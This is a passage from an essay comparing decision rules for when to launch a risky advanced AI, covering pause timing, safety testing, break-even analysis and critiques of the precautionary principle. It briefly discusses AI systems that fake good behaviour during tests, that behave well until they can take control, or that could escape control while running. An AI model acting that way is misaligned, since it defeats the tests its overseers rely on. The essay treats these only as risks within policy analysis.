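A less pessimistic version applies Hurwicz's mixture of best and worst to expected values instead of outcomes, giving a weight of α to the lowest expected value in the range and 1 − α to the highest. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) analyses a case in which one state has a probability of one third and two others share the remaining two thirds in unknown proportions. A bet that pays 1 in the first state has an expected value of one third. A bet that pays 1 in one of the other states has an expected value between 0 and two thirds, so it scores ⅔(1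 − α), and anyone with an α above 0.5 prefers the first bet, whose probability is known. A higher α means greater aversion to unknown probabilities.

*Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) adopts this version for a central planner because the planner can use the set of probabilities without deciding how likely each one is. But for a choice as simple as launching, α again works much like a probability. With a range of 1% to 95%, setting α to 0.5 gives the same result as setting *p* to 48%, and the committee launches for any α below about 0.95.

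### Who chooses the range?

A single pessimist can determine the decision under the worst-case version. If the committee includes every published estimate, Yampolskiy's 99.99% reduces the lowest expected value of launching to 0.001. If it leaves him out, it has to justify that by judging which probabilities are credible.

*Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza, 2025) studies how a planner should combine the beliefs of people who disagree. Its opening example is a policymaker deciding how to regulate AI when experts disagree over whether it will bring medical progress or human extinction. The planner also worries that everyone's model may be wrong. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule is the special case in which the planner has no such worry.

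He finds that under one plausible way of respecting people's preferences, this planner adopts one person's belief, as if that person were a dictator, and never blends everyone's beliefs. Part of the reason is that the planner may choose how large a set of beliefs to use, and a larger set can only lower an option's worst score. If the committee replaces a range of 10% to 40% with 10% alone, the score for launching rises from 6 to 9. A planner who picks the set under which welfare looks highest will therefore shrink it to a single point, which defeats the purpose of using a range.

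Blending becomes possible if people differ in what they value and their sets of beliefs overlap. The planner then uses only the beliefs that all the relevant people find plausible. Suppose one expert puts *p* between 5% and 20% and another puts it between 10% and 40%. They agree that 10% to 20% is plausible, whereas the combined range is 5% to 40%. If catastrophe is worth −20, a committee using the overlap launches, but one using the combined range refuses. Yampolskiy and LeCun probably have no overlap, so the committee could not use this method with them.

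Mudekereza's planner also gives more weight to people with narrower ranges, on the assumption that they know more. In the extreme case, someone who admits no doubt can impose their belief on everyone. This is troubling for decisions about AI, where a narrow range may reflect overconfidence and Hinton calls even his own numbers guesses.

Mudekereza uses AI only as an opening example, and his worked applications are medical treatment, asset pricing and macroeconomics. In the medical case, an established treatment is worth 2 whatever happens, and a new one is worth 1 according to one expert and 4 according to another. If the planner trusts them equally, the new treatment has the higher average, 2.5. A planner who dislikes disagreement may still give the new treatment to only part of the population, and to fewer people as that dislike grows. The committee cannot spread the risk of extinction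 this way.

*Prices vs. Quantities* (2026) considers a regulator who wants an industry to reduce some harm but is uncertain about the costs and benefits. A regulator who seeks robustness to that uncertainty has reason to prefer a fixed quantity to payments that vary with how much the industry does. By analogy, a regulator might prefer to cap the computing power used to train AI rather than tax it. But the model concerns harmful by-products in general, and the risk of an AI catastrophe may not rise and fall with computing power as pollution does with output.

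A range for *p* also leaves out the undescribed possibilities that the residual state was meant to cover. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on risk analysis for frontier AI, contrasts AI with medicines. The harm from a medicine is often familiar, and researchers mainly need to find out how likely it is, such as the chance of liver damage at a given dose. Many of the possible benefits and harms of frontier AI have not yet been imagined.

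### Good enough across many models

Policy analysts who work on deep uncertainty often avoid choosing a range or a weight. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes *robust decision-making*, in which analysts use computer models to stress-test strategies against many plausible futures. They look for the conditions under which each strategy fails rather than trying to predict which future will occur.

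The decision rule for this method is *robust satisficing*, which means choosing the option that gives a good enough result across the widest range of models. Suppose the committee considers three values of *p* and three of *G*, which combine into nine models. The expected value of launching in each model is as follows.

| Value of success, *G* | *p* = 5% | *p* = 30% | *p* = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
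| 1.2 | 1.14 | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 2.85 | 2.10 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 9.50 | 7.00 | 2.00 |

Refraining is worth 0.98 in every model. If the committee considers 0.9 good enough, refraining passes in all nine models and launching in six, so the committee refrains. If it requires 1.5, launching passes in five and refraining in none, so it launches. There is no single cut-off for *p*, and the decision depends on how good an outcome the committee requires. It is more willing to take risks if it would regard the status quo as a failure.

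In their 2022 paper *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad ask whether the rule is plausible only because people tacitly treat a strategy that works in more models as more likely to work. That would bring back the probabilities that deep uncertainty was supposed to rule out. They also ask why anyone should settle for good enough instead of looking for the best option that is robust. They answer both challenges partly by comparing models to voters: a choice can have broad support without anyone assigning the voters probabilities. The comparison is helpful, but it is clear how to count voters, while an analyst can split one pessimistic model into ten.

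Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that using many models, and involving the public in weighing them, can repair some of the trust that failed predictions damage. This claim is as much about how people should reach a decision as about which option is best. For example, the tests in the table show a developer that the case for launching is weakest when the benefits are modest, which is useful whatever rule the committee follows.

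The forum post *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* proposes using such methods to test AI governance policies over thousands of scenarios, without assigning probabilities to the scenarios. It aims to keep governance organizations from being taken by surprise, as people were by a company that openly refused even to try to be safe. The post is a research plan and has no results showing which AI policies are robust. In a discussion of a similar proposal, *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, a supporter concedes that choosing scenarios involves judgement and says that focusing on extremely unrealistic worst cases would be counterproductive.

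### Break-even analysis

Regulators can sometimes make a decision from a range alone, without adopting any special attitude to uncertainty. In Sunstein's example, a technology costs $500 million and brings benefits of at least $600 million, so the benefits exceed the cost across the whole range. He calls the method *break-even analysis*. Regulators work out the point at which the right choice changes and check whether the whole range lies on one side of it.

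In the shared example, the break-even point is the expected-value cut-off of 90%, so break-even analysis gives no answer for a range that includes 90%, such as Hinton's 1% to 99%. Sunstein acknowledges that the method cannot solve the problem if a technology's costs could be anything from nothing to human extinction and its benefits anything from nothing to trillions of dollars.

It is more useful for deciding on safeguards. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, the safety requirement that reduces the value of success from 10 to 9.9 breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.9 percentage points. At a 50% risk, a reduction of only 0.5 points is needed, because the requirement reduces value only if the launch succeeds, which is less likely. Whatever the initial risk, a reduction of slightly more than one point is enough. Two committee members who put *p* at 10% and 50% can therefore both support the requirement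 if they agree that it would lower the risk by at least two points, even if they would vote differently on the launch.

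## Delay: how each rule values waiting for safer AI

So far, the committee has had to launch now or never, but it might also be able to wait while researchers make the system safer. In the shared example, the option to wait lowers the cut-off under expected value from 90% to about 21% for a moderately impatient committee, and to about 1% for a perfectly patient one.

Suppose safety work lowers *p*, the probability of catastrophe at launch, at a proportional rate of *r* per year. If *r* is 10%, a 50% risk falls to about 45% after one year and 30% after five. The background risk, *b*, is now an annual rate that continues until a successful launch ends it. At 0.1% a year, it adds up to the original 2% in about twenty years. The cut-off, *p*\*, is now the level to which *p* must fall before the committee launches.

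### Maxipok's stopping point

A committee that follows maxipok picks the launch date with the best chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. If the risk today is *p*₀ and the committee launches after *t* years, humanity has to survive both the wait and the launch. The probability of this is

e^(−*bt*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))

Another year of waiting lowers the risk at launch by about *rp*. It also exposes humanity to a background risk of *b*, but this makes a difference only if the launch would have succeeded, so the cost is *b*(1 − *p*). The committee should launch when the gain and the cost are equal, at

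*p*\* = *b*/(*b* + *r*)

With *b* at 0.1% and *r* at 10%, the stopping point is about 1%. If the risk today is 10%, the committee waits 23 years. Its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is then 96.7%, compared with 90% if it launches at once.

Damon Binder proposed a simple deployment model of this kind in 2021. As Bostrom summarizes it, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. "Safety" here has to mean the chance of a successful launch, 1 − *p*, which grows at a proportional rate of *rp*/(1 − *p*). Setting that rate equal to *b* gives the formula above. Binder's model ignores differences between good futures, so it amounts to using maxipok to choose the launch date.

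If safety work achieves nothing, *r* is zero and the stopping point is 100%. A constant background risk would eventually destroy humanity, so even a slim chance of a successful launch is better than waiting forever. This holds only if the background risk never fades. If that risk came to only 2% in total, as in the original example, a committee following maxipok would refuse a 3% risk that nobody could reduce.

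The stopping point also depends on whose survival counts. A government that saw a 1% annual chance of being destroyed in a nuclear war, and cared only about its own survival, would launch the AI once the risk of AI catastrophe fell to 9%. If a new safety technique cut that risk from 15% to 8%, this government would launch, even though waiting longer would be better for humanity as a whole.

### Impatience

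Under expected value, a delay also postpones the benefits of success. Suppose those benefits are worth far more than anything that happens during the wait, and that the committee discounts the future at a rate of *ρ* per year. Another year of waiting then costs it a share *b* + *ρ* of the expected prize, where under maxipok it would cost only *b*. The stopping point becomes

*p*\* = (*b* + *ρ*)/(*b* + *ρ* + *r*)

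At a discount rate of zero, this is the same as maxipok's. At 3%, it is about 24%.

In the shared example, the committee also gets some value from the status quo while it waits. If each year after success is worth *G* ordinary years, the numerator falls by *ρ*/*G*. With *G* at 10 and a 3% discount rate, the stopping point is 21%.

| Discount rate, *ρ* | Stopping point, success vastly better | Stopping point, success ten times as good | Wait if the risk today is 50% and success is ten times as good |
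|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1% | 1% | 39 years |
| 1% | 10% | 9% | 17 years |
| 3% | 24% | 21% | 8.5 years |
| 5% | 34% | 30% | 5 years |

When the choice was now or never, the cut-offs were 90% under expected value and 2% under maxipok. Much of that gap disappears when the committee can wait, and all of it does if the committee is also perfectly patient. A patient committee loses almost nothing by postponing a very long and good future, so it cares mainly about the chance of reaching it. If the future lasts a billion years, a ten-year delay removes a hundred-millionth of it. Bostrom notes that he made a similar point in 2003, that even very long delays could in theory be worthwhile from an impersonal standpoint if they reduced existential risk.

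The two committee members who disagreed about a 10% risk might therefore agree to wait 23 years. But if the member who uses expected value discounts the future at 3%, they still vote to launch today. Their reason is now impatience, a value that a colleague can question without questioning expected value.

This agreement depends on safety continuing to improve. Suppose researchers could never get the risk below 10%, and the total background risk was 2%. Once they reached 10%, waiting would no longer help, so a committee using expected value would launch and one using maxipok would not.

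### Who dies during the wait

Bostrom's now-or-never model allowed a risk of up to 97%. In his timing models, waiting ends at much lower levels of risk, but these models also include a different danger during the wait. That danger is ordinary mortality, about 2.5% a year for people with 40 years left on average. This is 25 times the 0.1% background risk used above, but almost none of it threatens humanity as a whole.

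When life after success is vastly better than life now, Bostrom derives the formula above with mortality in place of *b*. With *r* at 10% and no discounting, the stopping point is 20%, compared with 1% for a committee concerned with humanity's survival. The difference comes from counting only people now alive, for whom dying of old age during the wait is as bad as dying in the launch, and not from impatience. Under this formula, Bostrom's planner would wait whenever the risk was above the stopping point, even if success were infinitely good.

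These are some of the waits Bostrom calculates without discounting, assuming success gives people about 1,400 more years of life of the same quality as now.

| Annual fall in risk | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
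| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an earlier launch. Suppose the risk today is 50%. If it falls by 1% a year, waiting a year lowers it by only half a percentage point. Meanwhile, 2.5% of people die, half of whom would have survived an immediate launch, so waiting loses more lives than it saves. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the first year of waiting lowers it by five points and is clearly worthwhile. If it falls by 99% a year, the risk after one year is only 0.5%, and there is little reason to wait longer.

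Discounting can lengthen or shorten the wait. For a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, a 3% discount rate lengthens it from 9.4 to 11.3 years, because most of the extra years of life are centuries away and count for little once discounted. But if life after success is twice as good, the same rate shortens the wait from about 9 years to 6.7, because impatient people want the better life to start soon.

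### A short pause, with tests

Safety work may go fastest once the system exists, because researchers can then examine it instead of guessing what it will be like, and can use it to help with their work. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. With a 3% discount rate and mildly diminishing returns, his planner pauses for 1.3 years, until the rapid progress ends, whether the initial risk is 20% or 50%. Bostrom calls this policy "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

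In this scenario, the planner launches AI when the risk of doing so has fallen from 50% to about 26%. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, a committee following maxipok would wait about 78 years, until the launch risk was below 5%. They choose different launch dates even though both assume the same schedule of safety progress.

Bostrom's planner would also wait longer if medical progress that didn't depend on superintelligence stopped people ageing before the launch. In the same scenario, if mortality fell immediately to the level he expects after success, the best pause at a 50% risk would lengthen from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to about 15 years if the discount rate were also 1.5% instead of 3%.

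Bostrom also considers a planner who doesn't know how dangerous the system is. The system's initial risk could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, all equally likely. Researchers test it each time their work has cut the risk by another 20%, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. If they ran a test immediately, a pass would lower the average estimated risk from 50% to about 20%, and a failure would raise it to about 80%.

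With testing, the planner decides after each result whether to launch or keep working, instead of fixing a launch date in advance. In the scenario above, the planner waits an average of 1.4 years to launch a system with a true initial risk of 1%, and 8.9 years for one with a risk of 99%. Compared with the best fixed pause, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another scenario, testing shortens the average wait by two years and slightly raises the risk. In both cases, the planner does better overall by responding to evidence.

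The model assumes that tests are crude but that systems don't fake good behavior during them. A system that behaved well only during tests would pass too often, and the planner would launch it too early. Bostrom adds that testing helps only if the people in charge are willing and able to change their decision based on the results.

### Keeping an irreversible choice open

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the value of waiting in a 1974 article on environmental preservation. A government that floods a valley for a dam cannot get the valley back if it later learns how valuable the valley was, but one that waits can still build the dam. The chance of learning more therefore counts against the irreversible option, even under plain expected value with no special aversion to risk.

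In the shared example, launching at a 10% risk has an expected value of 9. Suppose a test could establish for certain whether the system was safe. The committee would launch if it was safe and refrain if it wasn't, for an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.98, or about 9.1. That is only about 1% more than launching without the test, so a committee that maximizes expected value with a 3% annual discount rate would not wait a year for the result. Under maxipok, the same test raises the chance of an OK outcome from 90% to 99.8%, which easily outweighs a year's background risk.

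Under expected value, information is worth more if the committee can use it to repair the system. If the committee could repair every unsafe system, the expected value after the test would be 10 instead of 9.1. Tests that identify what is wrong are therefore much more valuable to this committee than tests that only help it decide whether to give up.

A society can also learn by using a technology on a small scale. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model the adoption of a technology such as generative AI when people learn about its risks over time. They find that society should adopt it gradually, slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster productivity growth means society should adopt it more slowly, because there is more to lose.

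In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by waiting, which delays a technology's benefits, from learning by doing, which may irreversibly scale up something dangerous. They propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far a company may scale up its technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. A company that takes too much risk may know things the regulator does not, and the regulator may be unsure what the company wants. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the cap still gives the best guaranteed result across all the possibilities they consider. The regulator uses expected value to weigh the technology's dangers but a form of maximin to handle its uncertainty about the company.

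Gradual adoption works well against dangers that first appear in a mild form. It helps less if a system behaves well until it is powerful enough to take control, because small-scale use then reveals little and the first clear evidence may come too late.

### Waiting has to bring safety or information

A pause that brings neither safety nor information only adds risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, makes this condition precise in a model of an AI company that divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. Some danger comes from each advance in capability, and some from running the current model, which continues during a pause. Let *m* be the fraction by which a month of safety research cuts all later risk, *A* the total risk still ahead, and *w* the monthly risk from running the current model. A short pause lowers the overall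 risk only if

*mA* > *w*

If the company learns nothing during the pause, *m* is zero and the pause can only add danger.

Gan's numbers come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements. In that scenario, AI developed at full speed goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A 12-month pause at the start, with the computing power for capability research moved to safety research, cuts that chance to 15%. Later pauses help less, and if safety research keeps only its usual share of computing power, pausing at about month 16 or later increases the danger, because the current model is already dangerous and there is little future risk left for new knowledge to reduce.

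This differs from Bostrom's advice to hurry first and pause later because his planner pauses before deployment, when the system poses no danger of its own. Gan's company, by contrast, keeps running a model that could escape control. The shared example can include this danger as extra background risk. If keeping the finished system for tests carried a 2% annual risk of escape, maxipok's stopping point would rise from 1% to 17%.

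Bostrom could reply that researchers learn more from a late pause. Gan tests a version of this idea in a scenario where safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of early knowledge goes out of date. The best time to start the pause then moves to about month 9. An early pause is still nearly as good in this scenario, because the later start lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 30% to 27%.

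A company may also be able to improve safety without delaying anything. In Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without postponing any advance in capability, though customers get reduced service. A committee should consider such measures before it decides how long to wait.

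### Pauses in Jones's growth model

In Jones's original model of how many years to run a risky AI, the planner could not make the AI safer before running it, and the economy stopped growing once the AI was turned off. Houlden (2024) changes both assumptions in a forum post, *‘The AI Dilemma’*.

If the economy would grow 2% a year without AI, the planner has less reason to take risks. In the nearly logarithmic case with 10% AI growth and a 1% annual risk, the planner runs the AI for 15 years instead of 37.

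Houlden then models a six-month pause that lowers the annual risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, assuming AI brings 30% growth. The pause helps only if the value of extra consumption falls slowly as people get richer, and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger risk reduction. In the best case, it increases the value of the future by about 3%. When it doesn't help, it reduces that value by around 0.4%, because the benefits lost to delay outweigh the added safety.

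When the planner can choose the length of the pause, the original post finds that pausing is worthwhile only if safety improves quickly and either returns diminish slowly or the discount rate is low. The best pause can then be long. In one case, it lasts 13 years and lowers the annual risk from 1% to 0.27%.

In August 2025, Houlden corrected this last result. The code had found the best choice among nearby ones instead of the best overall, and the corrected code finds more cases where the planner should pause. The post still contains the original table, but its zeros are not evidence that pausing is pointless. The correction does not affect the results for the fixed six-month pause.

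### Maximin, regret and fixed limits

The option to wait also matters for rules that use no probabilities. Suppose a year's delay reduces the value of success from 10 to 9.7 and there is no background risk. Safety work might turn out to be unnecessary, successful or hopeless.

| State of the world | Launch now | Wait a year, then launch | Refrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is already safe | 10 | 9.7 | 1 |
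| AI is unsafe now but safe after a year's work | 0 | 9.7 | 1 |
| AI stays unsafe | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Worst value | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Largest regret | 9.7 | 1 | 9 |

A committee using minimax regret launched at once when its only alternative was never to launch. Now that it can delay, it waits a year, because it gives up only 0.3 if the system is already safe and avoids a loss of 9.7 if a year's work is enough to make it safe.

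A committee using maximin still refrains, since a risk that falls by 10% a year never reaches zero. With a perfect test at the end of the year, the committee would wait instead. It would then launch only a safe system, so waiting would have the same worst value as refraining and better values in the other states. If the test could miss even one danger, the committee would refrain.

Under a fixed ceiling on the risk from the launch itself, the committee waits until *p* falls to that ceiling. If the risk starts at 10% and falls by 10% a year, it reaches a 1% ceiling after 23 years, the same wait as under maxipok. It reaches a one-in-a-million ceiling after 115 years, and by then there is an 11% chance that something else has caused an existential catastrophe. Launching immediately at a 10% risk would have given humanity a slightly better chance of avoiding one.

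A very strict ceiling can therefore lower humanity's chance of survival, even if the committee cares only about survival. The ceiling that maximizes this chance is near *b*/(*b* + *r*), so finding it requires estimates of both the background risk and the speed of safety progress.

Politicians may also promise that precautions will not delay AI too much. Gan studies a regulator who promises both a monthly ceiling on risk and a maximum delay of 12 months. In the scenario, the final model would be 57 times too dangerous without any safety research. Closing that gap would take at least 17 months even if all computing power went into safety research, and the deadline allows 30 months in total. If safety research is less than about 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep both promises. A regulator who cannot rule this out has to decide in advance which promise to give up.

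### Failed and partial pauses

The stopping points assume that the committee controls the launch and that safety work continues throughout the wait. Bostrom lists many ways a real pause could go wrong. Development might move to less careful countries or secret military programmes, or companies might spend their time on paperwork that does nothing for safety. A temporary pause might also become permanent.

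Some of these failures change the terms in the formula. If a badly designed pause slowed safety progress from 10% to 1% a year, maxipok's stopping point would rise from 1% to 9%. If the pause instead had a 1% chance each year of becoming a permanent ban, and the committee regarded permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, the stopping point would rise to about 10%. A committee that considered the status quo acceptable would not count the risk of a ban.

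A pause can also make the eventual launch more dangerous. If chips and algorithms keep improving while developers are barred from building stronger systems, progress may be extremely rapid when the pause ends. After five years at 10% a year, safety work has cut the risk by about 39%. A jump in capabilities that multiplied the remaining risk by 1.65 would cancel that reduction.

Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use up its lead by pausing to work on safety. Such a pause needs no new enforcement agency. It ends when a competitor catches up, so it is unlikely to become permanent, but it may also be very short. He estimates that current leads are a few months, which would cover the fastest phase of safety progress in his scenario but little else.

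Partial pauses are especially risky if a less careful rival keeps working. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that a rival launches first, with a 50% risk of catastrophe. Under maxipok, the committee's stopping point rises from 1% to about 25%, so it would launch its own system at a 20% risk rather than wait and let the rival launch first. This increase depends on how dangerous the rival's system is. If that system would always be exactly as safe as the committee's, the stopping point would return to 1%, because who launched first would not affect humanity's chance of survival.

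Real competitors also care about winning. Under standard investment theory, firms should delay irreversible investments when uncertainty is high enough, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that a race to build advanced AI can remove this incentive. In its model, a player who waits may lose power to a successful rival or die in a catastrophe that the rival causes. Because a catastrophe would hurt every player equally, the harm cancels out when they decide whether to launch first, so even the prospect of a worse catastrophe does not slow them down. Two developers could therefore both prefer a long joint pause and still launch early because each expects the other to.

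## Whether the rules are coherent

Even if a committee agrees on every probability and value, its decision rule can conflict with something else it believes about sensible choice. Philosophers have proved several such conflicts, many of them for rules that put avoiding catastrophe first. Expected value has its own problems when the possible benefits have no limit.

### Equal risks, unequal benefits

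*The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (Peterson 2006) starts with a simple precautionary rule that people should prefer whichever of two acts is less likely to have a fatal outcome, and be indifferent if both are equally likely to have one. A "fatal" outcome is any outcome bad enough to count as a catastrophe.

Maxipok, taken literally, has the same form. Someone who cares only about the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe prefers the option with the lower risk, and has no reason to prefer either of two options with the same risk. Suppose the committee can launch in either of two ways.

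| | Catastrophe (worth 0) | Status quo (worth 1) | Success (worth 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| Plan B | 10% | 20% | 70% |

Both plans have a 90% chance of an OK outcome, so under literal maxipok the committee is indifferent. But plan B is plan A with the chances of the two harmless outcomes swapped, so that the better one is more likely. Almost anyone would choose B. Peterson calls the principle behind that choice *covariance*: other things being equal, an act is better if its worse outcomes are less likely. Covariance therefore requires a strict preference for B, which contradicts the indifference that literal maxipok requires.

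The same thing happens with two catastrophes of different severity. If two plans each carry a 10% risk of catastrophe, but the catastrophe would probably be painless extinction under the first and permanent misery under the second, the rule gives no reason to prefer the first. Stewart (2025) uses this kind of case to prove his version of the theorem in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*.

None of this is much of a problem for Bostrom's position, since he offered maxipok only as a rule of thumb. But it does show that nobody should treat the probability of an OK outcome as the only thing that matters.

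### Breaking ties with expected value

The obvious repair is to drop the indifference and use expected value to break ties. Plan B then wins, with an expected value of 7.2 against 2.7. The philosopher Paul Bartha and his co-authors have explored a model of this kind, in which people first avoid catastrophe and then maximize expected value.

But exact ties are rare. If plan B's risk were 10.000001% instead of 10%, the committee would have to choose plan A, even if success were worth a million. Any difference in the risk of catastrophe, however small, now outweighs any benefit. In the shared example, the repair changes the decision only when *p* is exactly 2%.

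Peterson's second theorem is aimed at rules like this one. It relies on a continuity assumption called the *Archimedean condition*. Suppose an act becomes slightly worse because a harmless outcome becomes more likely relative to a strictly better harmless outcome. The condition requires that some non-negligible decrease in the relative likelihood of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for this.

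Expected value satisfies the condition. A plan with a 10% chance of catastrophe, a 45% chance of the status quo and a 45% chance of success has an expected value of 4.95. Moving one percentage point from success to the status quo lowers the expected value by 0.09. Cutting the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 1%, and adding those nine points to the status quo, raises it by the same amount. A committee that feared catastrophe more would need a smaller cut to offset the loss. But if a committee puts avoiding catastrophe above everything else, any cut more than makes up for the loss, so no cut can balance it exactly.

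Peterson (2007), in *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making*, sets out four conditions that cannot all hold: the precautionary rule without its indifference clause, the Archimedean condition, dominance, and preferences that rank all acts consistently. He rejects the precautionary rule because he considers the other three fundamental.

That conclusion is too quick, because only one of the theorem's conditions, dominance, has very wide support. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem 2017) points out that the Archimedean condition is not part of standard decision theory and that Peterson introduced it for this theorem. The better argument for the condition is that people make such trade-offs all the time. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson 2018) gives the example of AI research, which most people who have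 heard about its catastrophic risks still endorse because it promises fewer traffic deaths and more accurate medical diagnoses.

### Ignoring small differences in risk

Few defenders of precaution would give up a cure for cancer to avoid a one-in-a-trillion increase in the risk of catastrophe. They could say that the rule applies only when one option is *sufficiently* more dangerous than the other, and Peterson includes such a condition in the weakest version he considers. Stefánsson proves that the rule with this condition conflicts with *transitivity*, the principle that anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z should not prefer Z to X.

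Suppose the committee ignores differences in risk of less than one percentage point and then chooses by expected value. Its options are three versions of a system.

| Version | Risk of catastrophe | Value of success |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2.0% | 10 |
| Improved | 2.6% | 20 |
| Advanced | 3.2% | 40 |

The committee prefers the improved version to the basic one because it ignores the extra 0.6 points of risk, and it prefers the advanced version to the improved one for the same reason. But the advanced version is 1.2 points riskier than the basic one, so the committee must prefer the basic version to the advanced one. These preferences are circular, so someone could charge the committee a small fee for each swap and return it to the version it started with.

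A developer wouldn't even need to charge fees. If it releases one version at a time and the committee compares each with the last, the developer can raise the risk as high as it likes, even though the committee would have rejected the final version if it had compared it with the first. This is a practical worry for any regulator that judges a new AI model only by how much risk it adds over the previous one.

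A fixed threshold avoids the circle, since every option is either above it or below it. But Stefánsson proves that such a threshold conflicts with another principle, *sub-alternative dominance*. Under this principle, someone who prefers living in Boston to living in Miami in every season should prefer living in Boston overall. The principle applies only where the parts don't affect each other, so a person may still enjoy a drink on any given evening without wanting to drink every evening.

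A regulator with a 1% ceiling on the risk of catastrophe might approve a medical AI system with a 0.6% risk and an energy system with the same risk, but refuse the two together because their combined risk is about 1.2%. The regulator therefore can't safely judge each application on its own. It could keep a running total and stop at 1%, but its decisions would then depend on who applied first.

Stefánsson accepts that this failure may not count as incoherence. His proof also doesn't strictly cover extinction, because the two systems would then affect each other. If the medical system killed everyone, the energy system's benefits would disappear too. But the effect is slight when the risks are this small, and the regulator still has the same practical problem.

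### Boyer-Kassem's objections

Boyer-Kassem accepts Peterson's logic but thinks the theorems do not cover the cases for which people want a precautionary principle. The theorems require a list of possible outcomes that people can compare by likelihood. Before scientists linked chlorofluorocarbons to the ozone layer, no one had listed the layer's destruction as a possible outcome.

Peterson replied that the theorem assumes nothing about what the decision maker knows, only that outcomes have some ranking, which further information might reveal. Boyer-Kassem's rejoinder, *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017), largely accepts this for likelihoods. Peterson's reply is logically correct but gives little help to a committee that has to choose today. If the committee cannot tell whether launching or refraining is more dangerous, it cannot apply a rule that favours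 the less dangerous option.

His objection about values is stronger. People who put catastrophe first believe that no ordinary benefit can compensate for it, and may think the two are not comparable. They therefore never accepted the Archimedean condition, and the theorem shows only that their view conflicts with it. Boyer-Kassem does not see this conflict as a problem for them. On his reading, the theorem is useful because it identifies where precaution departs from cost-benefit analysis, and whether to depart from it is a question about values, not rationality.

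The philosopher Daniel Steel objects to the word "exactly" because people who can describe evidence only as "strong" or "minimal" cannot say which reduction in risk would precisely balance a given loss. Stefánsson answers that the contradiction with transitivity still follows from a weaker condition, which requires only that a benefit be *at least* enough to make up for some added risk.

Boyer-Kassem also argues that Peterson's formal rule misrepresents precaution, because it compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. He imagines a team sent to repair a leaking nuclear plant. To put numbers on his example, suppose one repair method would kill the team in a single scenario with a 10% probability, and another would kill them in five scenarios with a 5% probability each. Under Peterson's rule, the security service compares 10% with 5% and picks the second method, although it is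 more than twice as likely to kill the team. Stefánsson responds by applying the rule only where each option has a single fatal outcome, since failing in simple cases is already a serious problem for a principle. The objection doesn't help maxipok, because maxipok adds up the probabilities of all existential catastrophes.

### Stewart's generalization

Boyer-Kassem doubted that anyone could extend the theorem to values that people cannot compare. Stewart extends it by replacing preferences with a *choice function*, which takes a set of options and picks out the acceptable ones. Two options can both be acceptable without being equally good, so the framework can represent a committee that cannot rank safety against, for example, political freedom. It also allows for events whose likelihoods nobody can compare.

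The contradiction between the simple precautionary rule and covariance survives these changes, and Stewart no longer needs dominance or a complete ranking of the options to prove it. For the second theorem, he replaces the Archimedean condition with a much weaker one. It requires only that there be at least one pair of options such that:

- both have the same possible outcomes, none of them negligibly unlikely, and exactly one of them catastrophic;
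- one option is sufficiently more likely than the other to end in that catastrophe;
- the more dangerous option is nevertheless acceptable when these two are the only choices.

Under the precautionary rule, the more dangerous option in such a pair is never acceptable, so the contradiction is immediate.

The inference is so immediate that the condition amounts to saying that the rule has a counterexample. Someone who thinks the rule has none can consistently deny the condition, as Boyer-Kassem said. But on Stewart's version, a committee member has already given up the rule if they would accept a 3% risk instead of a 2% one, even in a single imaginary case, to make a cure for every disease much more likely. Appealing to incomparable values doesn't help defend the rule, because the condition never assumed that anyone could compare them.

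### Expected value first, precaution second

Stewart suggests that the trouble may come from applying trade-offs and precaution at the same time, and considers applying them in turn. The committee starts with a set of probabilities and keeps every option that has the highest expected value under at least one of them, which is the philosopher Isaac Levi's test of *E-admissibility*. It then picks the remaining option whose lowest expected value is highest, as under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule.

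In the shared example, if the range for *p* is 10% to 40%, only launching remains, because it is better throughout that range. If the range is 1% to 95%, both options remain, and the committee chooses to refrain in the second step. If the committee is sure of a single probability, the procedure is the same as expected value and the cut-off is 90%.

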